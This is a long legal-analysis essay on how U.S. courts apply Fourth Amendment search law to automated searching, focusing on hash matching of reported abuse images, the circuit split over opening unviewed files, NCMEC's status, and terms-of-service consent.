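# How Courts Have Applied Search Law to Automated Searching, and What That Suggests for AI Agents

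## What the law counts as a search, and the human searcher it assumed

Search law decides when government officials may go through a person's home, papers, belongings or data, and what follows when they do so unlawfully. In the United States it comes mainly from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution and the court decisions that interpret it. Judges worked out most of these rules for officers who open doors, read letters and follow suspects. Software now does much of that looking. Programs compare files against lists, sort the contents of seized computers and pull names out of company databases. Federal, state and local police agencies report using artificial intelligence for some of their work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). An AI agent would go further, taking a goal from an official and carrying out many steps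 towards it, such as querying databases and reading files, with little human direction. Since the 1970s, courts have been ruling on automated search, in which software examines data and returns some of it, whether or not a person has seen the rest. Those rulings are the closest guide to how courts would treat agents.

### The general warrant and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects people "in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. It also requires every warrant to be based on probable cause, supported by a sworn statement, and specific about the place to search and the persons or things to seize. A warrant is permission from a judge or magistrate, given before the search begins.

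The drafters of the Fourth Amendment had a specific abuse in mind, the general warrant, which left the choice of target to whoever held it. In 1763 the British secretaries of state ordered a "diligent search" for whoever had written, printed and published one issue of a satirical journal, *The North Briton*. The order named nobody. *Fourth Amendment, Historical Origins of* reports that officers searched at least five houses, arrested 49 people, most of them innocent, and took thousands of books and papers. In the American colonies, customs officials carried writs of assistance, which the legal publisher Justia describes as general warrants to enter any house in search of smuggled goods. The Massachusetts lawyer James Otis attacked these writs in 1761 in *Against Writs of Assistance*.

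Two requirements, probable cause and particularity, guard against that abuse. Probable cause means a fair probability, on the facts known, that evidence of a crime will be found in the place the police want to search. Particularity means that the warrant itself specifies the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The best-known statement of the particularity rule comes from *Marron v. United States* (1927), according to NC Criminal Law's *Particularly Describing the Evidence to Be Seized under a Search Warrant* (2018), a post on a University of North Carolina blog. The Supreme Court reasoned there that the requirement makes general searches impossible, because officers may not seize one thing under a warrant that describes another. Justia's *Particularity* explains that officers may therefore look only where the described thing could be. A warrant for a stolen piano, for example,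 does not allow them to search desk drawers.

The person who issues a warrant must be able to judge probable cause and must not do law enforcement work. But according to FindLaw, the Supreme Court has not required that person to have a federal judge's tenure and guaranteed salary.

### When looking becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment does not define "searches". For a long time the Supreme Court used a property test, under which officials conducted a search when they physically intruded on private property to get information. A closely divided Court applied that test in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), holding that police did not conduct a search by listening in on a conversation, so long as they did not trespass.

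That view ended with the Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening and recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth from which Katz phoned betting information from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. The appeals court found no violation because no agent had entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Amendment "protects people, not places," so its reach could not depend on a physical intrusion. The government pointed out that anyone could see Katz through the booth's glass. Stewart answered that Katz had shut the door to avoid being overheard, even if he could still be seen.

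The justices accepted that the agents had acted with restraint, listening only while Katz was using the booth and taking care to hear only him. A magistrate could properly have authorized what they did, but the evidence was still inadmissible because the agents had set the limits themselves instead of having a magistrate set them in advance. This reasoning also bears on software. If the police write a filter that returns three relevant lines out of a million, they have still set the limits of the search themselves.

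Later courts took their test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion in *Katz*. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. In a footnote twelve years later, the Court conceded a weakness in the first requirement. If the government announced on national television that it would enter all homes without warrants, people would stop expecting privacy at home, and the test, read literally, would no longer protect it. The justices wrote that judges would then have to ask what people ought to be able to expect.

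The second part has its own critics. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) summarizes Justice Neil Gorsuch's view that the whole test is hopelessly indeterminate and has no basis in the Amendment's text. He would ask whether the police had gone through a person's "papers" or "effects." The property test has survived alongside the privacy test. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) recounts that in *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that police had conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, because they had physically occupied private property to get information.

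Neither test settles whether police conduct a search when they use a device to sense something that an officer standing in the same spot could not. Early one morning in January 1992, two agents in a parked car spent a few minutes scanning Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, with a thermal imager. The scan showed that the roof over the garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the house, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The agents used the scan, informants' tips and utility bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

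In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that scanning a home with a thermal imager was itself a search. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's rule, the police search a home when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details that they could not previously have known without going in. The rule applied even though the imager produced only a crude picture of warm and cool patches. The Court repeated that officers still need not shield their eyes when they pass a house on a public road. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, argued that the heat had already left the building. A neighbor might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof, and Stevens thought the agents had likewise only drawn an inference from facts open to everyone.

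The disagreement about inference comes up again with software, which can draw private conclusions from records that look harmless one at a time. According to notes in a 2022 casebook edition of *Kyllo*, a thermal camera that attaches to a smartphone now sells for about $200. Read literally, the rule's phrase about general public use might mean that the same scan is not a search today, and protection could shrink as a tool gets cheaper.

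### Information in someone else's hands

Companies hold much of the information police want. In 1973, federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey distillery served grand jury subpoenas on two Georgia banks where Mitch Miller had accounts. Without telling Miller, the banks showed the agents his records and let them copy checks, deposit slips and statements. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a Supreme Court majority held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records. They belonged to the banks, and a depositor "takes the risk" that whoever he deals with will pass the information on, even if he shared it for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it confidential. A subpoena was therefore enough to get the records, and unlike a search warrant, a subpoena does not require a judge's approval beforehand.

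Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court extended this third-party doctrine to information recorded by a machine. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then making threatening calls to her. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company connected a pen register, a device that records the numbers a caller dials but not the conversation, to his line. It recorded a call to McDonough's phone, which the police used to get a warrant for his home. The justices held five to three that the police had not searched by using the pen register, because callers know that they are giving the number to the company.

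Smith conceded that he would have had no privacy claim in a number he read out to a human operator. He argued that the company's switching equipment was different because it could "remember" only what someone had programmed it to record, and the company did not usually record local calls. The majority declined to reach a different result just because "the telephone company has decided to automate." It reasoned that the equipment had replaced the operator, so giving it a number was the same as telling a person.

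Read broadly, these two cases would leave much of what people keep with an email, cloud or phone company outside the Amendment's protection. The Supreme Court has since rejected that reading for phone location records, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Both majorities distinguished those records from bank records and dialed numbers, and did not overrule the older decisions.

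### Why the label matters

The definition of "search" is argued over so much because the Fourth Amendment's other protections depend on it. If an act is a search, the police ordinarily need a warrant, with probable cause and particularity. If it is not, the Fourth Amendment does not apply, and the police can do it without suspicion or a judge's knowledge, repeatedly to one person or to everyone in a city. Kagan's majority opinion in *Chatrie* noted in a footnote that if getting location data were not a search, no warrant or anything else would limit what the police could demand. Legislatures can set limits, as Congress did in 1986 when it required a court order for pen registers, but the protection then depends on what the statute requires.

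Whether an act is a search also cannot depend on what the police find. Officers cannot know in advance what that will be, so the act has to count as a search, or not, from the moment it starts.

A defendant who shows that the police searched unlawfully will usually ask the judge to keep the evidence out of the trial. The exclusionary rule allows this within limits, which the Supreme Court tightened considerably in *United States v. Leon* (1984). Acting on a tip from an informant of unproven reliability, police in Burbank, California, watched several houses, obtained a warrant from a state judge, and found large quantities of drugs. A federal court later ruled that the warrant application had not shown probable cause, but the Supreme Court admitted the evidence. The majority reasoned that judges created the exclusionary rule to deter police misconduct, and that excluding evidence does not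 deter misconduct when an officer has reasonably relied on a magistrate's decision.

This good-faith exception does not apply if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate, or if the magistrate abandoned the judicial role. It also does not apply if the application was so thin that no reasonable officer could have believed it showed probable cause, or if the warrant was so plainly defective, for instance in failing to specify the place or the things, that no officer could presume it valid. The exception matters considerably for new techniques because the first officers to try one seldom have a ruling against it, so a court can find that a novel warrant violated the Constitution and still let the jury see the evidence it produced. A defendant therefore has to win three separate arguments: that the police searched, that the search was unreasonable, and that the evidence should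 be excluded.

### The searcher the rules took for granted

Search law developed around human searchers, and it rests on some assumptions about people that judges rarely had reason to state.

One assumption is that an officer's time is costly. Before the digital age, following a suspect for long was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken," a phrase the Supreme Court has repeated in several cases. The law could leave surveillance of public streets almost unregulated partly because police departments could afford so little of it. Phone location records and networks of license-plate cameras weaken this assumption, because they let one officer reconstruct weeks of a person's movements in moments.

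Human attention also limits searches, even when money does not. The officers of 1763 had no legal limit on whose papers they could take, but someone still had to read the papers. Software that scans a whole database removes this limit because it checks every record and returns only a few.

The rules also assume that an officer looking for one thing will see others. Someone who searches a bedroom for a gun will notice the letters and the medicine bottles. The requirement that a warrant specify what may be searched and seized limits this exposure, while the plain-view rule generally lets police seize evidence that lies open to them. Automated tools can reveal much less or much more than the rules assume. Hash matching, which tests whether two files are identical by comparing a short string computed from each, reports only a match, while software that indexes a whole seized computer can bring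 every file into view.

The law has also assumed that what no person has seen stays private. The legal scholar Orin Kerr (2026) proposes a similar rule in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*. He argues that whether a search has occurred, and how far it extends, should depend on the information exposed to human observation, however much raw data has passed through the filter. Company scans of private messages and government queries of stored data are the hardest cases for this assumption, since software may have gone through everything while officials have seen only the results.

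The majority in *Smith* counted a number as disclosed once the phone company's equipment had received it, even if no employee ever looked at it. If receipt by a machine can end a caller's privacy, a defendant may fairly ask why reading by a government machine should not count as a search. The likely reply is that the decision depended on the caller's choice to hand over the number, and the majority did rely mostly on that choice. The private search doctrine lets officials repeat, without a warrant, a search that a private party has already made. It raises the same question when only a company's software has examined the file.

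## Whether police may open a file that only a computer has matched

Courts disagree about whether the private search doctrine lets police open a file that only a company's software has examined. The question comes up mostly in prosecutions over child sexual abuse material. Email, storage and messaging companies scan for it, and federal law requires them to report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established. NCMEC sends these reports, known as CyberTips, to the police, often with a file that nobody at the company or NCMEC has opened. Three federal appeals courts and the Wisconsin Supreme Court allow an officer to open such a file without a warrant, while three other federal appeals courts require one.

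### From one person's judgment to an automatic report

Google trains employees and contractors to recognize child sexual abuse material. When one of them decides that an image qualifies, the company computes its hash, as Judge Reena Raggi explained in *United States v. Maher* (2024). A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. Google adds the string to a list and apparently keeps no copy of the image.

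When another user uploads a file, Google's software can compute its hash and compare it with the list. If the hash matches one on the list, the software can report the file to NCMEC without anyone looking at it. In its report on Ryan Maher, the defendant in that case, Google answered no to a question about whether it had viewed the entire contents of the file. It explained that a person had once viewed a file with the same hash and found apparent child pornography.

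In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Kevin Newsom (2026) described the same system in more detail. Each hash on Google's list has a code for the type of content, and several internet companies have agreed on these codes. If a suspicious file matches nothing on the list, an employee looks at it and may add its hash. NCMEC receives the file, the hash and the code whether a person or a program identified the file.

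### How often a match is wrong

The hash in Brillhart's case seems to have been an MD5 hash, which has 128 bits. That allows 2¹²⁸ different hashes, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If an unrelated file is equally likely to produce any of them, its chance of matching a list of ten million hashes is about 3 in 10³². A company that checked ten billion new files a day against that list for a century would have roughly one chance in 10¹⁷ of even one accidental match.

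Judges have relied on less impressive figures. Newsom collected several: a 99.99 percent probability that files with the same hash are identical, an error rate of one in fifty billion, and odds of 1 in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808, which is 2⁶³, not the figure for a 128-bit hash. A guide for judges puts the chance that any two sets of data share a hash at less than one in a billion. That is true, but if the chance were exactly one in a billion for each comparison, a list of ten million hashes would wrongly match about one innocent file in every hundred.

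These odds cover accidental matches, not deliberate ones. Cryptographers have known since 2004 how to build two different files with the same MD5 hash. Someone could build a harmless image and an illegal one as a pair, get the illegal one onto a company's list, and send the harmless one to a target. But nobody has a practical way to make a new file that matches a hash already on the list, so the trick works only for someone who also built the listed file. An investigator in Brillhart's case testified that a hash is a "unique" signature, which is not strictly true but is close enough for ordinary files.

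Changing a single pixel of an image changes its exact hash, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look alike. PhotoDNA, a widely used example, shrinks a picture, removes the color, divides it into a grid and records how brightness changes across each square. Two pictures match if the resulting numbers are close enough. PhotoDNA can catch slightly altered copies, as the Wisconsin Court of Appeals noted in *State v. Michael Joseph Gasper* (2024).

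The error rate of a perceptual hash has to be measured because nobody can work it out from the hash's length, and the result depends on how much difference the program tolerates. It can be hard to tell from a court record whether a company used exact or perceptual matching. In Maher's case, a Google manager stated in a declaration that the company's technology finds "exact or very similar images," which does not sound like exact matching alone.

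### What police may repeat after a private search

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a courier who opens a customer's parcel does not violate it unless acting for the government. Two Supreme Court cases about parcels set the limits on what officials may do after a private party has opened one.

In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a package of films went to the wrong recipient. People there opened it and saw boxes with suggestive drawings and explicit descriptions, but did not watch the films. Federal agents then watched them without a warrant. A divided Court held that the agents had gone beyond the private search.

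In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight carrier examined a damaged package, found a tube holding plastic bags of white powder, and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent inspected the tube and its contents without a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection because there was "a virtual certainty that nothing else of significance was in the package," so the agent could learn nothing the employees had not already told him. The Court also allowed a chemical test of the powder, which could show only whether it was cocaine. The ruling on the test matters more for software that searches seized computers.

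Lower courts generally let officials examine an item more closely than a private party did, but not examine items the private party hadn't. In 1990 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, accepted that FBI agents could spend longer than Federal Express employees had on the same box of magazines and tapes. In 2015 it ruled against an agent who had watched a video the private party had never played, but accepted his closer look at one the private party had watched. The Tenth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), where the internet company AOL had matched one attachment to an email, and NCMEC opened the email and three other attachments as well.

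Neither parcel case quite fits a hash match. The employees in *Jacobsen* had seen the powder itself, and the people in *Walter* had seen only a description. With a hash match, someone has seen a copy of the picture in another user's account, and a computer has established that this user's copy is the same.

### How the courts have divided

Maher uploaded an image to one of his Google email accounts on January 27, 2020, and Google reported it the next day. NCMEC did not open the file either. On March 16 it forwarded the file to the New York State Police, marked as unconfirmed. Investigator Laura Croneiser opened it without a warrant and described the picture in an affidavit dated July 21, asking a state judge for a warrant to search Maher's email accounts. The affidavit did not mention that Google's report rested on a computer match alone. Evidence from the accounts helped the police get a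 second warrant, for the house Maher shared with his grandparents. They found about 4,000 images and five videos there.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that Croneiser needed a warrant to open the file. Judge Raggi wrote that the match may well have given the police probable cause for one. The police had the file for four months before the affidavit, so applying earlier would hardly have slowed the investigation. But they had reason to believe at the time that they needed no warrant, so the judges applied the good-faith exception and upheld Maher's conviction, for which he is serving 294 months.

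The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighboring states, followed in *United States v. Lowers* in March 2026. According to Daigle Law Group's *Hash Hits, Human Eyes, and the Limits of Private Search* (2026), a user uploaded 156 files to a Google Drive account in September 2019, and Google checked them by hash matching. Police opened the reported files without a warrant. When officers followed up months later, Lowers confessed and directed them to more evidence. The court held that opening the files was an unlawful search but allowed the evidence officers found later, and Lowers stayed in prison.

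In July 2026, a court reached the opposite result in Richard Brillhart's case. Yahoo had reported 241 images and videos from his accounts, and its staff had viewed all of them. Google had reported four files. A person had viewed three of them, and only software had matched the fourth. Officer Katrina Lee of the Fort Myers police opened all the files from both companies without a warrant. Federal agents used what she saw to get warrants, and found a memory card in Brillhart's bedroom with 40 videos and 60 images.

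The Eleventh Circuit held that opening the matched file was lawful, so it did not need to consider good faith. It upheld Brillhart's convictions but ordered a new sentencing hearing because of an unrelated error. The dispute was about one file out of 245, so the evidence against him would have been strong without it.

The Wisconsin case is the only one of these four in which a trial judge excluded the evidence. Snapchat's scanning program flagged a video in Michael Gasper's account, and an employee of the state justice department was the first person to watch it, according to FindLaw. The trial judge considered that viewing part of an unlawful search of Gasper's phone. The state's court of appeals reversed the ruling in 2024, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the reversal on different grounds in January 2026, holding that police had stayed within the scope of Snapchat's private search.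 *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope of* (2026), from the Wisconsin State Public Defender, describes the decision as narrow.

The table also includes the older decisions that created the conflict. *Miller* here is a 2020 case about Google's scanning, not the 1976 bank-records decision of the same name.

| Case | Court and date | Warrant needed to open the file? | What happened to the evidence |
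|---|---|---|---|
| *Reddick* | Fifth Circuit, 2018 | No | Admitted |
| *Miller* | Sixth Circuit, 2020 | No | Admitted |
| *Wilson* | Ninth Circuit, 2021 | Yes | Conviction vacated |
| *Maher* | Second Circuit, October 2024 | Yes | Admitted because of good faith |
| *Gasper* | Wisconsin Supreme Court, January 2026 | No | Trial judge excluded it; higher courts disagreed |
| *Lowers* | Fourth Circuit, March 2026 | Yes | Later evidence admitted |
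| *Brillhart* | Eleventh Circuit, July 2026 | No | Admitted |

### Whether a hash is a label or the content

The three courts that require a warrant compared a hash to the descriptions on the film boxes in *Walter*. They also compared an unopened file to a sealed envelope or container, whose contents nobody can be sure of until a person opens it. Newsom rejected both comparisons. An image file is a long series of 1s and 0s that a computer turns into colored dots to display a picture, so opening the file does not reveal something inside it the way opening an envelope does. A hash function works on the same 1s and 0s, so Newsom concluded that a hash "is the content" rather than a description of it.

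He is right that the label is a poor comparison. A film distributor can print anything on a box, whereas a hash is computed from the file itself and changes when the file changes. But his conclusion goes too far. A two-megabyte photograph has about 16 million bits, and MD5 reduces it to 128. As Raggi pointed out, citing a 2005 article by Richard Salgado, nobody can work backward from a hash to the photograph. Someone with only the hash, without Google's list, would know nothing about what the picture shows.

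A hash seems to work like a serial number, identifying a file for anyone who already has a record of it. Everything the police know about the picture comes from the Google reviewer who looked at an earlier copy, and the match connects that reviewer's judgment to the new file. So the case for opening the file without a warrant depends on how much the police can learn from that judgment, and on whether it can count against a different user.

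### Whether a match tells police enough

Raggi held that Croneiser learned more than Google had. From a match alone, Google could not have reported the child's age, the number of children, whether adults were present or what was happening. Croneiser saw all of that when she opened the file. The Ninth Circuit had made a similar point in *Wilson*, stressing that the government looked at the images and obtained detailed descriptions that were missing from Google's report.

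Newsom replied that the Supreme Court never required such detail. In *Jacobsen* the employees reported little beyond white powder in a bag. In his view, the scope of a private search depends on which items the private party examined, not on how closely it examined them. Requiring a full description would also make the police's powers depend on how well a company writes its reports. Newsom's seems the better reading of *Jacobsen*, where the agent also looked more closely than the employees had. Google's code for the type of content gives police at least as much information as the freight employees gave the agent.

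However, "virtual certainty" has to cover both that the new file is the same as the earlier one and that the earlier one was illegal. The error rates that courts quote concern only whether the files are the same. If reviewers misjudged one image in ten thousand, a reviewer's mistake would be more than 10²⁷ times as likely as an accidental MD5 match. The software would then repeat the mistake for every user who had the same picture. Raggi noted that Google's declaration did not identify the reviewer in Maher's case or explain what a reviewer has to find before classifying an image, and Google apparently had not kept the image.

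The courts on the two sides also had different evidence. In Brillhart's case, an investigator and a Google records custodian testified that hashes are reliable, and nobody contradicted them. Prosecutors in the Maher and Lowers cases offered no such evidence. Better evidence might have weakened one objection in those cases, but it probably would not have changed the outcome in Maher's, because Raggi's main objection was that Google's software had compared hashes and the police had looked at a picture, which she treated as a different kind of search.

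Perceptual hashing weakens the argument for the police. PhotoDNA, which Snapchat uses, can match a file that differs from the one a reviewer saw. The matched file might include a caption, or a person cropped out of the reviewed copy, so the police cannot be as sure that they will find nothing new. In Gasper's case, Justice Rebecca Frank Dallet agreed that the evidence should not be suppressed, but wrote that the investigator had gone beyond Snapchat's search because the match did not show exactly what happened in the video. Courthouse News reported that she thought the majority had misapplied the doctrine and weakened the Fourth Amendment.

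### Whether a look at someone else's copy counts

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a defendant cannot challenge a police search of someone else's home or files. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that if Lowers could not have challenged a search of another user's files, a Google reviewer's look at those files could not take away his privacy in his own. The Second and Ninth Circuits took much the same view.

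Newsom answered that the question was whether Brillhart had any privacy interest left, not whose rights he could assert. The match showed that Brillhart's account now held the same file a reviewer had judged illegal. A private search of his own file had therefore linked him to it personally.

Each side can find support in *Jacobsen* because the Court gave two reasons for its decision. The agent already knew what was in the package, and private employees had already exposed that particular package. A hash match supports only the first reason, because police know with high confidence what the file is, but nobody has looked at the defendant's copy.

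If knowledge is what matters, the Eleventh Circuit is right, at least for exact hashes. But police generally need a warrant even when they are sure what they will find. If a reliable witness tells them that a locked suitcase contains a gun, they have probable cause but would ordinarily still need a warrant to open it. That suggests *Jacobsen* depended on the earlier exposure as well as on knowledge, which favors the courts that require a warrant. The best reply is that Google's software did examine the defendant's own file, bit by bit and more thoroughly than any person would. As the Sixth Circuit noted in *Miller*, people do not usually inspect pictures pixel by pixel. Whether the software's examination ends the user's privacy depends on whether reading by a machine counts as exposure, which the Supreme Court has never settled for files of this kind.

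A person had once judged the image in Brillhart's case, so Newsom left open, in his fourth footnote, whether a private search must involve a human being at all. The question would arise directly if an AI classifier flagged a picture that no person had ever seen.

### The petition in Gasper's case

Gasper's lawyer, Joseph Owens, asked the U.S. Supreme Court in April 2026 to hear the case. Wisconsin at first declined to respond, but the justices requested a response and scheduled the petition for their private conference on September 28, according to the Court's docket in *Michael Joseph Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026). On behalf of a privacy group, Schaerr, Jaffe and Miller (2026) argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae* that the lower courts were divided over whether officials may view images that only a computer has matched.

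The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) gave practical reasons for the U.S. Supreme Court to turn the case down. It suggested that the Court had no jurisdiction yet, and argued that a win would not help Gasper because the files police found on his phone would remain in evidence. Owens plans to challenge the warrant for Gasper's home and devices when the case returns to the trial court. On October 5 the justices sent several other cases back to lower courts and asked for the federal government's views in others, but the Court's *Order List* (2026) does not include Gasper's petition in either group.

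The Supreme Court has not ruled on hash matching, so an officer in Florida may open a matched file without a warrant, while an officer in New York needs one. Prosecutors in states that require a warrant will also find it harder to rely on the good-faith exception. No binding decision prohibited Croneiser from opening Maher's file without a warrant when she did so, but a New York officer who did the same today would have trouble claiming good faith.

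In a related *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) ask the justices whether accepting a company's terms of service allows the government to search a user's files without a warrant. If the justices ruled that it does, police could open reported files whether or not a person had already seen them.

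## When a company's scanning counts as the government's

The private search doctrine helps the police only if the company that scanned a file was acting for itself. The Fourth Amendment also binds private parties who search as the government's agents. If Google scanned in that role, every scan would be a government search, made without a warrant and without suspicion of anyone in particular. It would no longer matter whether a Google employee had opened the file before the police did. Defendants have made this argument for years, mostly without success. *NCMEC CyberTipline Reports and the Fourth Amendment* (Phoebus, 2026), an outline for defense lawyers, lists eight federal appeals rulings against it, covering AOL, Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

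### What federal law requires

Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, companies must report apparent abuse material to NCMEC only if they know of it. The statute explicitly does not require them to monitor their users or search for such material. A company that fails to report what it has found faces fines of up to $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for later ones, according to Schaerr and colleagues. A companion section protects companies from prosecution for passing the material on and preserving it.

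According to Park's *Digital Dog Sniffers* (2025), the tipline received more than 36 million reports in 2023, over 90 percent of them from five services. Companies typically find this material by hash matching, so most of the reports probably begin with scanning that the statute does not require. Taken alone, the duty to report gives a company a reason not to scan, since a company that never scans will have little to report.

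### How courts identify a government agent

A search can count as the government's even if no law requires it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railroads to give breath and urine tests to workers who broke certain safety rules. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the rules overrode conflicting state laws and union contracts, barred railroads from giving up the power to test in a contract, and gave the government a right to the results.

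Lower courts have turned this into more specific tests. In the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a defendant must show both that the government knew of the search and acquiesced in it, and that the searcher meant to help law enforcement rather than serve its own ends. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken By ECSPs To Rout Out* explains that the Second Circuit looked for "significant encouragement" in a 2025 case about the messaging app Kik. The court found no sign that NCMEC had played a part in Kik's decision to scan.

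### Whether NCMEC is part of the government

NCMEC is a nonprofit corporation, but it does work that looks like policing. *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) concerned an email that AOL reported and NCMEC opened. In an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity.

Gorsuch looked at what NCMEC does and gave little weight to its legal form. Congress has given NCMEC powers that no other private body has, whereas a private security guard who investigates a theft has no more power than any other citizen. Companies must send their reports to NCMEC alone. When NCMEC confirms that it has received a report, the company must preserve the evidence as if a government agency had asked. NCMEC's staff may knowingly receive and view abuse images, which would ordinarily expose a private person to prosecution. As much as 75 percent of its budget came from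 the federal government, almost a quarter of its board represented government or law enforcement bodies, and the FBI kept staff in its building. The Supreme Court had already classed Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as governmental, and Gorsuch thought the case for treating NCMEC the same way was stronger.

Gorsuch also concluded that NCMEC would have been the government's agent even if it were not part of the government. Nevertheless, the trial judge again refused to exclude the evidence against Ackerman, and in 2020 the Tenth Circuit upheld that decision under the good-faith exception. The Fifth Circuit disagreed with Gorsuch in 2021, and the Seventh Circuit has assumed that he was right without deciding the point.

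If NCMEC is governmental, its analysts need a warrant or an exception before they open a file. Its dealings with companies also become government dealings, so defendants can argue that the companies work for the state.

### Chatstep, Microsoft and Google

Guy Rosenschein argued that Microsoft and Chatstep, a chatroom service that used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, had acted for NCMEC. He had uploaded images to Chatstep under the name "Carlo" in July and August 2016. Chatstep reported him, investigators traced his internet address to Albuquerque, and police found more than 19,000 images and 2,000 videos in his home.

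The Tenth Circuit rejected the claim that Chatstep and Microsoft were government agents in *United States v. Rosenschein* (2025) because both companies had their own reasons to act. Chatstep worried about its reputation, its users and its advertisers. It found PhotoDNA through a web search, applied for it twice, and waited about a year to register for NCMEC's tipline despite several emails urging it to. Microsoft had built PhotoDNA partly to protect its brand. The court distinguished *Ackerman* because Congress pays NCMEC to fight child sexual exploitation but has told companies they need not search.

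The judges found a business reason too easily. Chatstep had given the government direct access to its logs, and the court counted this as serving Chatstep's interests because it saved the company time. Most cooperation with the police could pass that test, since helping them is often less trouble than refusing. Gorsuch had warned in *Ackerman* that a person can have a private purpose and still be a government agent. The court's second reason for its ruling was that Rosenschein could not reasonably expect privacy in images he had shared with strangers in a public chatroom, and his 210-month sentence stands.

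The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about Google in *State v. Rauch Sharak* in February 2026. Google's software flagged four files in Andreas Rauch Sharak's Google Photos account, and an employee viewed them before Google sent its report to NCMEC, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026). The Wisconsin State Public Defender says NCMEC sent the report to the state justice department, which passed it to local police, who viewed the files without a warrant. Police later searched his home under a warrant and found more.

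Rauch Sharak argued that federal statutes had made Google an agent of the government. The justices unanimously disagreed. As Courthouse News reported, Justice Janet Protasiewicz wrote that the answer depends on how far the government took part in the search, and it had taken no part in Google's scan of all Photos accounts. An earlier Wisconsin decision had listed several considerations, such as whether the police encouraged the search and why the private party made it. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin's summary, the court clarified that the ultimate question is whether, in all the circumstances, the private party acted as the government's instrument or agent. Rauch Sharak had the burden of proof, and the court had only a few agreed facts, so a defendant with evidence of closer cooperation with the government might do better.

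### The case for treating scanning as a public function

Defendants make their strongest case when they combine the parts of the system. Congress fines companies that don't report abuse material, protects those that do, and makes them preserve the evidence. It also funds NCMEC, which collects the reports and supplies companies with hash lists and software. In the case of Adam Blocker, a Dropbox user, Dropbox had promised to tell NCMEC about any abuse material it detected, and NCMEC had agreed to provide software to help find it. Schaerr and colleagues add that companies may be liable under other laws for hosting the material, so in practice they have little choice but to scan. They also point out that automated searching now goes far beyond what any police force could afford to do with human staff.

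Courts reply that companies would scan anyway. In *United States v. Blocker* (2026), the Seventh Circuit compared Dropbox to FedEx, which courts routinely treat as private even though it regularly tells the Drug Enforcement Administration when it finds drugs in parcels. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that customers might leave a service that distributed child pornography, and that Congress had left the choice to search "in private hands."

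The courts have the better argument under current law. The railroads in *Skinner* needed federal rules to remove legal obstacles to testing their workers, whereas Dropbox already had access to the files on its servers. The legal protection Congress gave companies also covers reporting and preserving, not the decision to scan. But a test that depends on motive offers little protection, because every large company has its own reason to scan, which is to protect its reputation. A company could let officials choose what its software looks for and still give a sincere business reason for agreeing. To identify such an arrangement as a government search, courts would have to give more weight to what officials did and less to why the company agreed.

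### Whether accepting the terms gives up the right

Even if a company's search counts as the government's, the user may have consented to it. Dropbox's terms of service let it examine files for illegal use and disclose them for any of five purposes, including preventing abuse of the service and performing "a task carried out in the public interest." In 2018 Dropbox reported files that Blocker was sharing with others. The FBI then got a warrant for his devices and Dropbox data and found more. He pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal, and is serving 120 months.

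Easterbrook doubted that Dropbox had acted for the government, but he upheld the conviction for the same reason as the trial judge, that Blocker had agreed to the search. The Second, Fourth and Sixth Circuits have found similar terms insufficient, partly because the terms state that a company *may* look at files, not that it will. Easterbrook saw no reason why that should matter, since a person who tells the police "You may search my house" has consented whether or not they go in. He also rejected the idea that consent must end all privacy, because a driver who lets an officer open the trunk can still keep the neighbors out of it.

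Easterbrook's court had already taken this view in a 2019 case where T-Mobile had given agents location data to help identify who had robbed one of its stores. He accepted that few people read these contracts, but he would enforce them unless a term was unconscionable, and Blocker had not argued that any was.

The comparison is weak because the driver and the homeowner give permission to the police, while Blocker gave his to Dropbox. Phoebus cites a Second Circuit ruling that a hotel guest who lets the cleaners in can still keep the police out. In *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024), Orin Kerr argues that terms of service have little or no effect on Fourth Amendment rights, which apply against the government, not a company.

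Easterbrook could answer that Dropbox, unlike most hotels, reserved a right to disclose what its staff see. That difference supports letting Dropbox hand over what they have already seen, but it gives less support for letting officials look further than Dropbox did. Dropbox's list of purposes also includes complying with an "appropriate government request." If an option to disclose amounts to consent, officers might get a user's files just by asking for them. The Seventh Circuit did not discuss that possibility.

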